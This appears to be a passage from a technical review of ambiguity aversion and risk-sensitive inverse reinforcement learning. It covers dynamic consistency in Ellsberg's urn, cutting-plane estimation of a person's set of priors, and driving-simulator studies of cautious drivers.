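Economists derived the same recursion from *dynamic consistency*, a condition on a person's choices over time. Suppose two plans agree up to now, and the person will rank the first at least as high as the second at the next step, whatever happens. Dynamic consistency requires them to rank the first at least as high now. Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, prove that someone who satisfies the maxmin axioms at every point is dynamically consistent if and only if their set of priors is rectangular and they update each prior by Bayes'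 rule.

Ellsberg's three-colour urn, with its 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones, shows what can go wrong otherwise. Someone draws a ball and, before revealing its colour, tells the person whether it is yellow. Iyengar uses this version, with other colours, as an example of a set that is not rectangular. For a maxmin person who considers every mix possible and updates each prior by Bayes' rule, the lowest chances of winning are:

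| Bet | Before the news | After hearing "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Before the news, the person prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" because it covers exactly 60 of the 90 balls. After hearing "not yellow", they can win that bet only with a black ball, and there may be none, so they now prefer "red or yellow". If the news is "yellow", both bets win. The person can therefore foresee that "red or yellow" will look at least as good whatever they hear, yet they choose "black or yellow" beforehand.

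One reply is to enlarge the set of probabilities until it is rectangular. The chance of "not yellow" lies between 1/3 and 1, and so does the chance of red given "not yellow". Combining the two freely lets the probability of red run from 1/9 to 1, although the person knows that it is 1/3. The lowest chance of winning with "black or yellow" falls to 0 even before the person learns whether the ball is yellow, while that of "red or yellow" stays at 1/3. The person is now consistent, but no longer makes the choice that Ellsberg's respondents typically made. Iyengar calls the enlarged set "a very counterintuitive prior". He still considers rectangularity appropriate for many problems with a limited number of steps, because the ambiguity at different times typically has independent sources. Epstein and Schneider accept that dynamic consistency may be limiting, but point out that anyone who drops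 it has to explain how the earlier and later selves settle their disagreement.

Another reply is to keep the original set and let the person stand by their plan. They chose black together with yellow because the two hedge each other, and that reason still holds after they hear "not yellow". But this makes the person's later choices harder for an observer to interpret, because they depend on what might have happened as well as on what can still happen.

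Changing the updating rule does not remove the problem either. Under maximum-likelihood updating, the person keeps only the priors that made the news most probable. "Not yellow" is most probable if all 60 unknown balls are black, which makes black twice as likely as red. The person then stays with "black or yellow". But someone who first preferred a bet on red alone to one on black alone would now switch to black, so the reversal occurs in the other pair of bets. Zierhut (2019), in *Dynamic Inconsistency and Inefficiency of Equilibrium*, compares the two rules for traders who have several priors and incomplete preferences. Updating every prior by Bayes' rule keeps those traders dynamically consistent, while maximum-likelihood updating prevents news from creating new ambiguity. In the urn example, news creates ambiguity under Bayes' rule because the probability of red is exactly 1/3 at first,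 but anywhere from 1/3 to 1 after "not yellow".

The smooth model has the same difficulty. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, find that it needs a condition similar in spirit to rectangularity.

### When experience removes ambiguity

How much a driver learns from watching the leader depends on what the priors describe. If each prior specifies one braking probability and treats the steps as independent, Bayes' rule leaves that probability unchanged, because the prior gives no weight to any other value. After a thousand steps the range is still 0 to 0.6, except that the leader's first braking rules out 0.

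The range narrows with observation if each prior is a distribution over the probability of braking. Suppose each prior has the weight of ten earlier observations, with a share of brakings between 0 and 0.6. After the leader has braked 6 times in 20 steps, the probability of braking at the next step is between $6/30 = 0.20$ and $12/30 = 0.40$. After 60 brakings in 200 steps, it is between 0.29 and 0.31.

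A person can also drop priors that fit the record badly. In *Essays on Learning Under Ambiguity*, a dissertation on portfolio choice and asset pricing, investors discard the models with low likelihood and update the rest by Bayes' rule. Nilim and El Ghaoui build sets for planning in a similar way, by keeping every distribution that gives the observed frequencies a high enough likelihood. Suppose the driver starts with fixed probabilities from 0 to 0.6 and drops any whose likelihood is less than a tenth of the best one's. With a collision weight of 1, a maxmin driver would then choose these gaps in the two driving tasks:

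| Leader's record | Priors that remain | Gap in task A | Gap in task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 6 brakings in 20 steps | 0.12 to 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| 60 brakings in 200 steps | 0.23 to 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.23 |

The driver's dislike of collisions is the same in every row. An observer who pooled the three stages and averaged the gaps would infer a set from about 0.12 to 0.50, and would predict a gap of 0.50 in task A for an experienced driver who actually chooses 0.37. Practice before a recorded test can therefore change what the recording measures. The direction of the change is also informative, because the gaps in the table approach 0.3 from opposite sides, whereas a driver with a single belief that fell from 0.5 towards 0.3 would shrink the gap in both tasks.

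Experience does not always have this effect. Epstein and Schneider (2007), in *Learning Under Ambiguity*, compare three urns, each containing five balls that are black or white. A coin toss decides the colour of one ball in each urn. In the first urn, two of the other four balls are black and two are white. In the second, the person knows only that the other four include at least one of each colour, and every draw comes from this same urn. In the third, a new administrator replaces those four balls before each draw, again including at least one of each colour, without knowing what earlier administrators did.

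Before any draws, the second and third cases look identical. After many draws, a person in the second case should know the urn's composition and no longer mind betting on it. In the third case, they can hope to learn only the colour of the coin-toss ball. If it is black, the next urn still holds anywhere from two to four black balls, so the chance of drawing black remains between 0.4 and 0.8. Epstein and Schneider offer these as intuitions about sensible behaviour, without experimental data. They cite a result by Marinacci (2002) that repeated draws from an unchanging urn eventually resolve the ambiguity. In their own model, the set of distributions can grow when new evidence is surprising.

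A driver who follows one leader with steady habits is like someone with the second urn. A driver who meets a different leader on every trip is closer to the third case, and may stay cautious however much they drive. An observer who pools the second driver's trips has less reason to worry about drift.

### Robust planning with noisy choice

People do not choose the same gap every time, even in the same situation. Many methods of inverse reinforcement learning allow for this by assuming that a person picks better actions more often, without always picking the best. Mai and Jaillet (2021), in *Robust Entropy-regularized Markov Decision Processes*, combined this assumption with a worst case over distributions. They wanted to infer rewards from experts who are cautious because they do not know how the world will respond to their actions. If the worst case can differ for each state and action,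 the value of action $u$ in state $x$ and the chance of choosing it are

$$h(x,u) = r(x,u) + \gamma \min_{q} \mathbb{E}_q[V(x')], \qquad \pi(u \mid x) = \frac{e^{h(x,u)/\eta}}{\sum_{u'} e^{h(x,u')/\eta}}$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $x'$ is the next state and $\eta$ sets the amount of noise. The value of a state is $V(x) = \eta \ln \sum_u e^{h(x,u)/\eta}$, and Mai and Jaillet prove that repeated updating finds this value.

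Suppose the driver can choose only a gap of 0.3 or 0.6 in a single round of task A. With priors from 0 to 0.6, the highest expected cost is 0.93 for the narrower gap and 0.84 for the wider one. At $\eta = 0.1$ this driver picks the wider gap about 71 per cent of the time. A driver who trusts the stated probability of 0.3 faces expected costs of 0.51 for the narrower gap and 0.60 for the wider one, and picks the wider gap only 29 per cent of the time. At $\eta = 1$ the two drivers pick the wider gap 52 and 48 per cent of the time, so an observer would need many more choices to tell them apart.

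Mai and Jaillet also cover the case in which one worst-case distribution applies to every action available in a state. This matters when a person randomizes, because tossing a coin between red and black in Ellsberg's Urn I helps only if the same worst case applies to both colours. On the road, a shared worst case is more natural if the leader's braking does not depend on the follower's gap.

In both versions, the observer already knows which set of distributions the expert considers. Inferring that set from the expert's actions is a further problem.

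### Caution short of the worst case

Some people may be cautious about an unknown probability without planning for the worst one. Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, asked when such a person can still plan with a Bellman equation. In their ambiguity-averse Markov decision processes, the person has a distribution over possible transition probabilities. A plan has an expected return under each possibility, and a risk measure turns the distribution of these returns into one score. The transition probabilities are either drawn once and then fixed (static) or redrawn at every step.

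For example, suppose a process gives a reward of 1 at each step and continues with probability $X$, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Each step's reward counts half as much as the one before. If $X$ is static, the average value of the process is $2\ln 2 \approx 1.39$, but one step of the Bellman equation, started from that value, gives $1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 \approx 1.35$. The equation fails because a process that has survived a step probably has a high $X$, and a calculation based only on the current state misses this. If $X$ is resampled at each step, survival gives no information about the next $X$, and the equation holds with a value of $4/3$.

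Benyamine and colleagues prove that this problem is general. They consider risk measures that depend only on the distribution of returns and never give a better return a lower score. Only the worst case and the best case satisfy the Bellman equation with static probabilities, while the plain average also satisfies it with resampled probabilities. CVaR and the entropic risk measure fail in both settings. The entropic risk measure gives the same ranking as the smooth model with the exponential $\varphi$ used for the driver above.

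Researchers therefore have a computational reason to model people as planning for the worst, whether or not people do so. A moderately cautious driver who believes in one fixed braking probability may choose a gap that depends on the leader's whole record. An observer who models the gap as a response to current positions and speeds would miss that dependence. The observer could add the record to the state, or apply a risk measure at each step to the remaining cost, as Singh and colleagues do in the multi-step version of their driver model. Benyamine and colleagues note that such nested scores are harder to interpret.

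## How can a set of priors be recovered from observed actions?

Every gap a maxmin driver chooses reveals something about their set of priors. With a collision weight of 1, for example, a gap of 0.6 in task A shows that the driver is guarding against a braking probability of 0.6. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models* (Majumdar, Singh and colleagues, 2017) turned this reasoning into a general method, and Singh and colleagues later extended it and proved a convergence result. The observer begins with every possible distribution of the disturbances and uses each action to rule some out.

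### Cutting away distributions

Suppose the observer knows the person's costs and wants to recover only the set of priors $\mathcal{P}$. Let $g_j(u)$ be the cost of action $u$ if the $j$-th disturbance occurs. The person picks the action $u^*$ with the lowest worst-case expected cost over $\mathcal{P}$.

Some distribution in $\mathcal{P}$ gives the action $u^*$ an expected cost at least as high as any other member does, and no small permitted change in the action would lower the expected cost under that distribution. If there were no such distribution, the person could improve their worst case by adjusting the action slightly. These requirements come from the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which hold at the solution of a constrained optimization problem.

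The observer doesn't know $\mathcal{P}$ but can still use the conditions:

1. Start with all distributions over the disturbances.
2. Take an observed action $u^*$. Among all distributions under which no small permitted change would lower the expected cost, find the one that gives $u^*$ the highest expected cost. Call that cost $\tau'$.
3. Remove every distribution that gives $u^*$ an expected cost above $\tau'$.
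4. Repeat with the next observed action.

For a single action variable that is not at one of its limits, step 2 is

$$\tau' = \max_{v} \sum_j v(j)\,g_j(u^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j v(j)\,g_j'(u^*) = 0$$

where $v$ ranges over probability distributions and $g_j'$ is the slope of the cost. Everything here is linear in $v$, so this is a linear program, which a computer solves quickly. At the smallest permitted gap the slope may also be positive, because the driver has no way to make the gap smaller.

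In task A, the expected cost of a gap $u$ is $u^2 + 2p(1-u)$, where $p$ is the probability of braking. Its slope with respect to $u$ is $2u - 2p$. At a gap of 0.6, the slope is zero only if $p = 0.6$, which gives an expected cost of 0.84. The observer keeps the values of $p$ for which $0.36 + 0.8p \le 0.84$, which are those no greater than 0.6.

In task B the expected cost is $5 + u^2 - 2p(2+u)$, with the same slope. At a gap of 0 the slope is $-2p$, which must not be negative, so $p = 0$ and the expected cost is 5. The observer keeps the probabilities for which $5 - 4p \le 5$. Every probability meets this condition, so the gap of 0 rules out none of them, which is correct because this driver's range starts at 0. A driver with priors from 0.1 to 0.6 would have chosen a gap of 0.1 in task B, and the same calculation would have ruled out everything below 0.1.

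Some actions don't let the observer remove any distributions, even when there are many left to remove. For example, without the added constants, a maxmin driver hedges by choosing a gap of one half. That gap has the same expected cost under every distribution, so the observer can't remove any. The method also doesn't use the fact that 0.5 must belong to the driver's set.

### Why the estimate is too large rather than too small

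If the person acts exactly as the model assumes, the method never removes a true prior. The distributions that the observer considers in step 2 include the person's own worst-case distribution, so $\tau'$ is at least as high as the person's true worst-case cost. No member of $\mathcal{P}$ gives the observed action a higher expected cost than this worst-case cost. The remaining distributions therefore form an *outer approximation*, a set that contains the true set and may be larger.

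With two disturbances, the slope condition usually leaves a single distribution, and the cut is then as tight as the action allows. With three or more, the cut can be loose. Suppose the leader in task A can brake gently, which adds the usual delay of 1, or hard, which adds a delay of 2. A driver puts the total probability of braking between 0 and 0.6 and assumes that half of all brakings are hard. The driver again chooses a gap of 0.6, and their highest expected cost is 1.14. From the slope condition, the observer learns that the worst-case probability of braking is 0.6 in total, but not how it divides between gentle and hard. The expected cost is highest if all braking is hard, so $\tau'$ is 1.44. The cut therefore doesn't exclude a leader that is certain to brake gently, because that distribution gives an expected cost of only 1.16.

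Singh and colleagues tighten the cuts by searching only the distributions that earlier observations have not ruled out. If the observer had already learned that the probability of hard braking is at most 0.3, the search in this example would give the correct value of 1.14.

The guarantee that no true prior is lost holds only if the person acts without error. Suppose a driver with priors from 0 to 0.6 misjudges the distance once and keeps a gap of 0.4 in task A. The observer removes every prior above 0.4, and later gaps of 0.6 can't restore them. If the observer searches only the remaining priors, none of them makes a gap of 0.6 optimal, so the observer can at least detect the conflict. A change of attitude causes the same problem. Majumdar and colleagues describe a person who changes from risk-averse to risk-neutral partway through a recording. Their method would still classify the person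 as risk-averse, because it can't restore what it has removed.

### What the method is guaranteed to find

Singh and colleagues proved a convergence theorem for single-step decisions with known costs. It requires the following:

- The observer sees infinitely many optimal actions, in states that come arbitrarily close to every state in some convex, closed and bounded region.
- The cost under each disturbance is strictly convex in the action and continuous in the state.
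- For each disturbance, the actions that keep the cost below any given level form a bounded set.

Under these conditions, the set that remains in the limit gives the correct action in every state of the region. The proof shows that after each cut, the action just observed is optimal for both the remaining set and the true one. Continuity then extends this result to states the observer never saw. Without convexity, the remaining set still contains the true one, but Singh and colleagues leave open whether the predictions become correct.

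The theorem guarantees matching actions, but not recovery of the true set of priors, so an estimate that predicts perfectly in the recorded situations can fail in a new one. For example, if the observer only ever sees the hedging driver in the task without the added constants, no observation narrows the estimate, and it remains the full range from 0 to 1. That range correctly predicts a gap of one half in this task. But it would predict gaps of 1 in task A and 0 in task B, where a driver with priors from 0.4 to 0.9 would choose 0.9 and 0.4.

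In a more varied environment, the set itself can be estimated from a few observations. Singh and colleagues simulated a person controlling a random system with ten state variables, five action variables and three disturbances. The errors in predicted actions had dropped sharply after 10 observations, and the estimated set was close to the true one after about 20. These conditions were favourable, because the simulated person made no mistakes and the observer knew the cost function.

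### When the cost weights are unknown too

Usually the observer doesn't know the costs and wants to estimate them. Suppose the cost under disturbance $j$ is a weighted sum of known features, $g_j(u) = \sum_h c(h)\,\phi_h^{[j]}(u)$, with unknown cost weights $c(h)$. Rescaling all costs doesn't change a maxmin person's choices, so the observer can let the weights sum to 1. The expected cost under a distribution $v$ is then

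$$\sum_{j,h} v(j)\,c(h)\,\phi_h^{[j]}(u)$$

The unknown weights and probabilities now multiply each other, so step 2 is no longer a linear program. Majumdar and colleagues make it linear again by treating each product as a single variable, $z_{jh} = v(j)\,c(h)$. These variables are non-negative and sum to 1, and the observer makes the cuts in the space of products instead of the space of distributions. The products that remain after the cuts are enough to predict actions, so the observer does not need to separate the weights from the probabilities.

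An observer who wants to know what the person cares about does have to separate them. Singh and colleagues use the fact that both probabilities and weights sum to 1:

$$\sum_j z_{jh} = c(h), \qquad \sum_h z_{jh} = v(j)$$

This works exactly only if the table of products has *rank one*, meaning that it is a list of probabilities multiplied by a list of weights. Suppose the two features are lagging behind and being too close, and the table has 0.5 for "leader holds speed, lagging" and 0.5 for "leader brakes, too close", with zeros elsewhere. Summing the entries gives each event probability one half and each feature weight one half, but those values would make all four products 0.25, so no person could have produced this table. The linear program leaves out the rank-one condition because it is not linear. Singh and colleagues therefore suggest checking whether the corners of the remaining region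 are close to rank one and whether they give similar weights. In a simulation with three features and 200 observations, the estimated weights clustered tightly around the true ones.

The two driving tasks are much less informative. Let $c_1$ be the weight on lag and delay, including the missed exit, and $c_2$ the weight on being too close, so that $k = c_2/c_1$. With the products as variables, the gaps of 0.6 and 0 rule nothing out. In task A, for example, a driver who doesn't mind being close and is certain that the leader will brake is indifferent between all gaps, so the observer can't exclude that driver after seeing a gap of 0.6.

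Ruling out such odd cases would not settle the matter. If $p$ is the highest braking probability in the driver's set, the gap in task A satisfies

$$\frac{u}{1-u} = k\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

For a gap of 0.6, the left side is 1.5. A driver with a collision weight of 1 and priors from 0 to 0.6 would produce this value, and so would a driver with a collision weight of 3.5 and priors from 0 to 0.3. Both would also choose a gap of 0 in task B, so the observer can't tell from these two gaps whether the driver is more afraid of collisions or thinks that braking may be more likely.

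### Preparing for a disturbance and reacting to it

One way to separate the two explanations is to watch what the driver does after the leader has braked. The probability of braking no longer matters then, so the driver's response depends on the cost weights but not on the set of priors.

The multi-step model of Majumdar and colleagues uses this. A new disturbance occurs at regular intervals and lasts until the next one. Before it occurs, the person *prepares* by steering towards a state from which they can recover well. Afterwards they *react* to the disturbance that occurred. The person plans one course of preparation, but a separate reaction to each possible disturbance. For example, a cautious driver might drop back just before the leader's next manoeuvre and close up again once it is clear what the leader is doing.

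An observer sees only one of those reactions, since only one disturbance occurs, yet judging the preparation requires the cost of all of them. Majumdar and colleagues fill in the rest as follows:

1. Estimate the cost weights from the recorded reactions, by standard inverse reinforcement learning.
2. Use these weights to compute how the person would have reacted to each disturbance that did not occur.
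3. Combine the recorded and computed reactions into a cost for each disturbance, and cut the set of priors as in the single-step method.

An error in the weights causes errors in the computed reactions, which in turn cause errors in the set of priors. Chen and colleagues, who use a similar model, warn that its performance depends heavily on how well the observer recovers the costs. The separation also works only for features that matter during the reaction. If a loss is the same whatever the person does after the disturbance, the observer can't learn its weight from the reactions.

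This version assumes that the person looks only one disturbance ahead. Singh and colleagues let the person look further, which makes the missing reactions much harder to compute, because each one now includes a plan for later disturbances. The optimality conditions become nonlinear in quantities that the observer can't see, and the search for a cut becomes intractable. Singh and colleagues therefore give up cutting and fit a set of a prescribed form:

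$$\mathcal{P}_r = \{\, v : a_i^{\top} v \le b_i - r_i \ \text{ for each } i \,\}$$

The observer chooses the vectors $a_i$, which fix the directions of the boundaries. Each $b_i$ is the largest value that $a_i^{\top}v$ can take, so with $r = 0$ the set contains every distribution. Raising an offset $r_i$ moves one boundary inwards. In their study of drivers, Singh and colleagues used eight boundaries to set an upper and a lower limit on the probability of each of the leader's four manoeuvres. With enough directions, this form can reproduce any set with flat faces.

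They also limit the person's options to a few typical control sequences and allow for mistakes. The person picks sequence $u$ with a probability proportional to $e^{-\beta \tau(u)}$, where $\tau(u)$ is the worst-case cost of the sequence, including later steps, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. The observer then uses maximum likelihood to find the offsets and cost weights that make the recorded choices most probable.

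For example, suppose the driver in task A can choose only a gap of 0.3 or 0.6, picks the wider one 7 times out of 10, and has a collision weight of 1. With $\beta = 10$, the best-fitting upper limit on the braking probability is 0.59. The three narrow gaps do not lower the estimate to 0.3, as a single one would under the cutting method. But the estimate depends on the assumed value of $\beta$, and would be 0.73 with $\beta = 5$ or 0.52 with $\beta = 20$. An observer who assumes too low a $\beta$, and so thinks the driver is less consistent than they are, will therefore overestimate the upper limit.

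Singh and colleagues acknowledge that this approach loses both guarantees of the single-step method. The fitted set may not contain the true one, and there is no proof that the predictions become correct. The likelihood is also not convex in general, so a search may not find the best-fitting set. But the method can handle people who plan several disturbances ahead and sometimes make mistakes.

### Choosing disturbances that reveal more of the set

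A passive observer may see the same situation many times. After one exact observation of task A, observing it again adds nothing, because it repeats the same cut. But the observer sometimes controls the disturbances. For example, a robot driving the leading car can choose when to brake, which affects the situation the follower faces next.

Chen and colleagues proposed a rule for making that choice. The direction of a cut depends only on the costs of the observed action under the various disturbances, so the robot can predict it without solving the linear program. For each manoeuvre available to it, the robot works out the state that would follow, samples many possible actions by the person, and computes the direction of the cut that each would produce. It then scores manoeuvre $j$ by how much these directions $\varphi'$ differ from the directions $\varphi_k$ of earlier cuts that removed something:

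$$U(j) = -\sum_k \mathbb{E}\bigl[\cos(\varphi_k, \varphi')\bigr]$$

Here $\cos$ is 1 for identical directions and $-1$ for opposite ones. The robot picks manoeuvre $j$ with a probability proportional to $e^{U(j)}$.

Suppose one manoeuvre leads to task A and another to task B, and the observer has already made a cut from task A. Cuts come from above in task A and from below in task B, so their directions are opposite. The manoeuvre that leads to task A scores $-1$ and the other scores $1$, so the robot picks the one that leads to task B with probability $e/(e + e^{-1})$, or about 88 per cent.

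Chen and colleagues compared this rule with random disturbances on six simulated systems, each with three disturbances and a simulated person who acted optimally. They ran both versions 30 times on each system, for 100 steps per run, and tested the predictions on 200 further actions. The average error fell faster and varied less from run to run with the rule. They show this as error curves and give no overall figure for how many observations the rule saves.

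Their evidence from human drivers is much weaker. They recorded people driving behind a leader that chose its manoeuvres with fixed probabilities rather than by the rule, and checked afterwards whether the rule would have favoured the manoeuvres that led to useful cuts. For one participant, a single moment produced most of the boundary of the estimated set. Chen and colleagues count it as support that the rule would have chosen acceleration then with probability 0.42. But the fixed probability of acceleration was already 0.4, so the rule would hardly have made it more likely. The printed probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4 add up to more than 1, so at least one must be wrong.

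The rule also assumes that the person's set of priors stays fixed while the robot probes it. A leader that brakes more often to learn about the driver also gives the driver evidence that braking is common. Chen and colleagues accept that people adapt to the disturbances they see and note that the original method makes the same assumption.

### Assuming the form of a person's caution

Instead of estimating a whole set, an observer can assume a formula for the person's attitude to uncertainty and estimate a few parameters. This takes less data but can describe fewer kinds of people. Suppose the observer assumes that the driver knows the true braking probability of 0.3 and minimizes CVaR. The gap of 0.6 in task A then implies that the driver considers only the worst half of cases, because braking makes up $0.3/0.5 = 0.6$ of that half. The observer can use this one gap to predict the gap in task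 B. Holding speed is the worse event there and has probability 0.7, so it makes up all of the worst half and the driver should keep a gap of 0.

That prediction is right for the driver with priors from 0 to 0.6. A driver with priors from 0.2 to 0.6 also chooses 0.6 in task A, but 0.2 in task B. The cutting method would use the second gap to raise the lower end of the estimated range. No value of the CVaR formula's single parameter fits both gaps.

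Ratliff and Mazumdar (2019), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, assume a formula from prospect theory, which describes people as judging outcomes by comparison with a reference point $y_0$, such as the status quo:

$$v(y) = \begin{cases} k_+\,(y - y_0)^{\zeta_+} & \text{if } y > y_0 \\ -k_-\,(y_0 - y)^{\zeta_-} & \text{if } y \le y_0 \end{cases}$$

The factors $k_+$ and $k_-$ set how strongly gains and losses count, and the exponents determine whether the person seeks or avoids risk for each. The observer adjusts these parameters step by step until the recorded actions become likely. Each parameter has a plain meaning, which is an advantage over a set of distributions. However, the method computes expectations with the environment's actual probabilities, so it can represent caution only as an attitude to gains and losses.

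Ratliff and Mazumdar tested the method on simulated agents in a grid of squares with small rewards and penalties. Using 1,000 recorded paths per agent, they estimated behaviour whose average distance from the true behaviour was between 0.01 and 0.05, on a scale where 0 means identical choice probabilities and 1 means no overlap. When they fitted a different formula from the one the agent used, the average distance was 0.015. But that formula was a smoothed version of the original with almost the same shape, so the test gives little evidence of how the method would perform on an agent who guards against a worst-case prior.

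Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023), in *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, let the observer design the questions. In each round the observer sets the probabilities of the outcomes for every available action, and the person picks the best action. Their model of the person combines a cost function with a weighted average of CVaR at different levels. They assume that the true model is on a finite list of candidates, and prove that randomly designed questions identify it as the number of questions grows. In their simulations, carefully designed questions identified it much faster. The observer gives less weight to candidates under which the observed choices would have been costly, rather than eliminating them permanently. Cheng and colleagues argue that this could make the method more robust to a person's mistakes.

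They also point out that whether an observer can identify a coherent risk measure at all is still largely an open question in inverse reinforcement learning. They cite the theorem of Singh and colleagues as an answer for single decisions with known, strictly convex costs, but the hedging driver example shows that even there an observer may learn to predict every action without learning the set. Questions like those Cheng and colleagues use would not reveal a set of priors either. The person knows the probabilities in every question, so the answers measure their attitude to risk, not how they would act without those probabilities.

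## What have driving and reaching experiments found?

Singh and colleagues tested their likelihood method on ten people who followed an erratic leader in a driving simulator. The researchers told the drivers what the leader might do, but not how likely each manoeuvre was. If the drivers acted on a set of priors, a model that uses such a set should predict their driving better than one that assumes they knew the probabilities.

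### Following an erratic leader

Participants drove with a steering wheel and pedals and were told to follow the leader as closely as possible while staying behind it and avoiding a collision. Every 1.5 seconds the leader picked a new manoeuvre at random. It did nothing, accelerated or decelerated with probability 0.3 each, and changed lanes with probability 0.1. Participants knew the four manoeuvres and their timing, and knew that the leader would not react to them.

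Each person had about a minute to get used to the simulator. The researchers used the next minute of driving to fit the models and another minute to test them. The leader went through the same sequence of manoeuvres for every participant.

The driver model looks two manoeuvres ahead and has six cost weights, for being within 2.5 metres of the leader (roughly where the cars collide), falling further behind, driving at a different speed, changing acceleration abruptly, being out of line sideways and leaving the road. The comparison model has the same costs, look-ahead and kind of noisy choice, but it minimizes expected cost under the true probabilities.

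The fitted sets of priors differed widely between drivers. Driver 2 kept about six car lengths back on average and often slowed down before the leader did. In this driver's set, the probability of braking ranged from about 0.5 to 0.85, and acceleration was unlikely. Driver 5's set was nearly the reverse, with a very low probability of braking and a wide range for acceleration. Driver 4 stayed about three car lengths back, and the fitted set was small and not noticeably biased towards any manoeuvre.

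The set-of-priors model reduced the prediction error in the test minute by these percentages, compared with the model that used the true probabilities:

| Driver | Distance to leader | Forward speed | Sideways position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22.0 | 23.1 | 22.2 |
| 9 | 18.6 | 17.1 | 16.3 |
| 6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 13.3 | 14.3 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 10.1 | 10.4 | 21.4 |
| 8 | 9.7 | 10.5 | 7.3 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 12.7 | 10.7 |
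| 7 | 3.9 | 8.1 | 8.4 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 5.0 | −2.7 |
| 4 | 2.6 | −0.3 | 12.0 |

Predictions of distance improved for all ten drivers, by 10.6 per cent on average. Each figure is an average over 51 segments of 1.5 seconds, which total slightly more than the stated minute.

For driver 2, the set of priors helped at a moment when a collision was a real danger. The gap had shrunk to less than four car lengths, and the model correctly predicted, with a probability of about 0.89, that the driver would brake to widen it. The comparison model predicted that the cars would move even closer. The set-of-priors model did clearly worse at four other moments, when the cars were five or six lengths apart. At one of them, it underestimated how much the driver would speed up because the fitted set made braking likely and acceleration unlikely. Singh and colleagues attribute this to slight overfitting, which is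 plausible because they estimated eight boundaries and six cost weights from about a minute of driving.

An earlier version of the experiment, by Majumdar and colleagues, gave a less consistent result. Ten people used a joystick to follow a leader that picked one of five actions every 2 seconds, while a bar on the screen counted down to the next one. The most cautious participant dropped back just before each new action and closed up again afterwards. The model with a set of priors predicted distance from the leader better than the comparison model did for eight of the ten people, by as much as 30 per cent. But for participant 9 its error was about twice as large (11.6 against 5.6), because the estimated set covered almost every possible distribution. Averaged over all ten people, the errors were nearly equal, at 5.85 for the set of priors and 5.96 for the comparison model. Without participant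 9, they were 5.2 and 6.0.

### Did the drivers act on ambiguity?

Both papers acknowledge that participants may have formed an idea of the probabilities during practice, in which case they faced risk rather than ambiguity. This concern is greater for the later study, where the leader braked about every third time. In the joystick version, the leader had only a 0.025 probability of slowing down per action. In a minute with 30 actions, there was a 47 per cent chance that it would never slow down, so participants could learn very little about how often to expect it.

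The choice of comparison model is also a problem, because some drivers may have had a single, mistaken belief about the leader. A driver who was sure that the leader would brake 70 per cent of the time would be neutral towards ambiguity, but a model that used the true figure of 30 per cent would still predict their behaviour badly. Singh and colleagues did not fit a single belief to each driver, so their results don't show how much of the improvement required a set of probabilities.

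The two driving tasks show how large this effect could be. If the collision weight is 1 and a driver acts on priors from 0.5 to 0.85, the driver's gaps are 0.85 in task A and 0.5 in task B. A model with the true probability predicts a gap of 0.3 in both tasks, an average error of 0.375. A model with a single belief of 0.675 predicts a gap of 0.675 in both, which cuts the average error by more than half, to 0.175, without introducing any ambiguity.

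The range fitted to driver 2 is also hard to explain as honest uncertainty. By the end of the training minute, each driver had seen about 50 manoeuvres. If the leader brakes with probability 0.3, the share of brakings among 50 manoeuvres has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{50}} \approx 0.065$$

Two standard errors either side of 0.3 gives a range from about 0.17 to 0.43, but driver 2's fitted range starts at 0.5. Driver 2 had less evidence at the start of the minute, but that would widen the range in both directions and would not exclude 0.3. Drivers 2 and 5 saw the same sequence, so the leader's behaviour cannot explain why driver 2's fitted range made braking likely and driver 5's made it unlikely.

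Driver 2 may have misjudged the probability or been more cautious than the evidence required. The fitted set could also reflect something other than probabilities. Majumdar and colleagues noticed that their most cautious participant dropped back even further than their model predicted, and suggested that this person may have overestimated how much the leader would slow down. An observer who assumes that drivers know the size of each disturbance will tend to attribute such behaviour to a higher probability.

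The sideways predictions give a further reason for doubt. Singh and colleagues expected little improvement there, since the danger came mainly from the leader's braking and accelerating, and they describe the two models as comparable. The sideways errors were small, between 0.19 and 0.42 metres, but they fell by 11.0 per cent on average, as much as the errors in distance. Predictions for Driver 4, whose fitted set showed hardly any caution, improved by 12 per cent. Part of the gain may therefore come from the model's flexibility rather than from the drivers' fear of braking. The error measure also averages over all the paths a model predicts, so a model can score better simply by spreading its predictions less widely.

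### The fitted cost weights

Singh and colleagues report four of the six cost weights for drivers 2 and 5:

| Cost | Driver 2, set of priors | Driver 2, true probabilities | Driver 5, set of priors | Driver 5, true probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being too close | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Falling behind | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| Difference in speed | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
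| Abrupt changes in acceleration | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

They argue that driver 2's weights are very similar under the two models, so the better predictions must come from the set of priors. This is mostly right, although the weight on being too close nearly doubles. The recording is also least informative about that weight, because the penalty applies only within 2.5 metres and driver 2 was usually about 25 metres back. I would not treat either model's estimate of it as a measure of how much driver 2 minds a collision.

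Driver 5's weights depend much more on the model. The weight on being too close is 0.12 times the weight on falling behind with the set of priors, and 0.81 times with the true probabilities. Singh and colleagues attribute this driver's early braking to uncertainty about whether the leader would accelerate. I find this explanation hard to follow, because someone who thinks braking unlikely and worries that the leader will pull away has a reason to speed up.

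### Steering a ball that drifts at random

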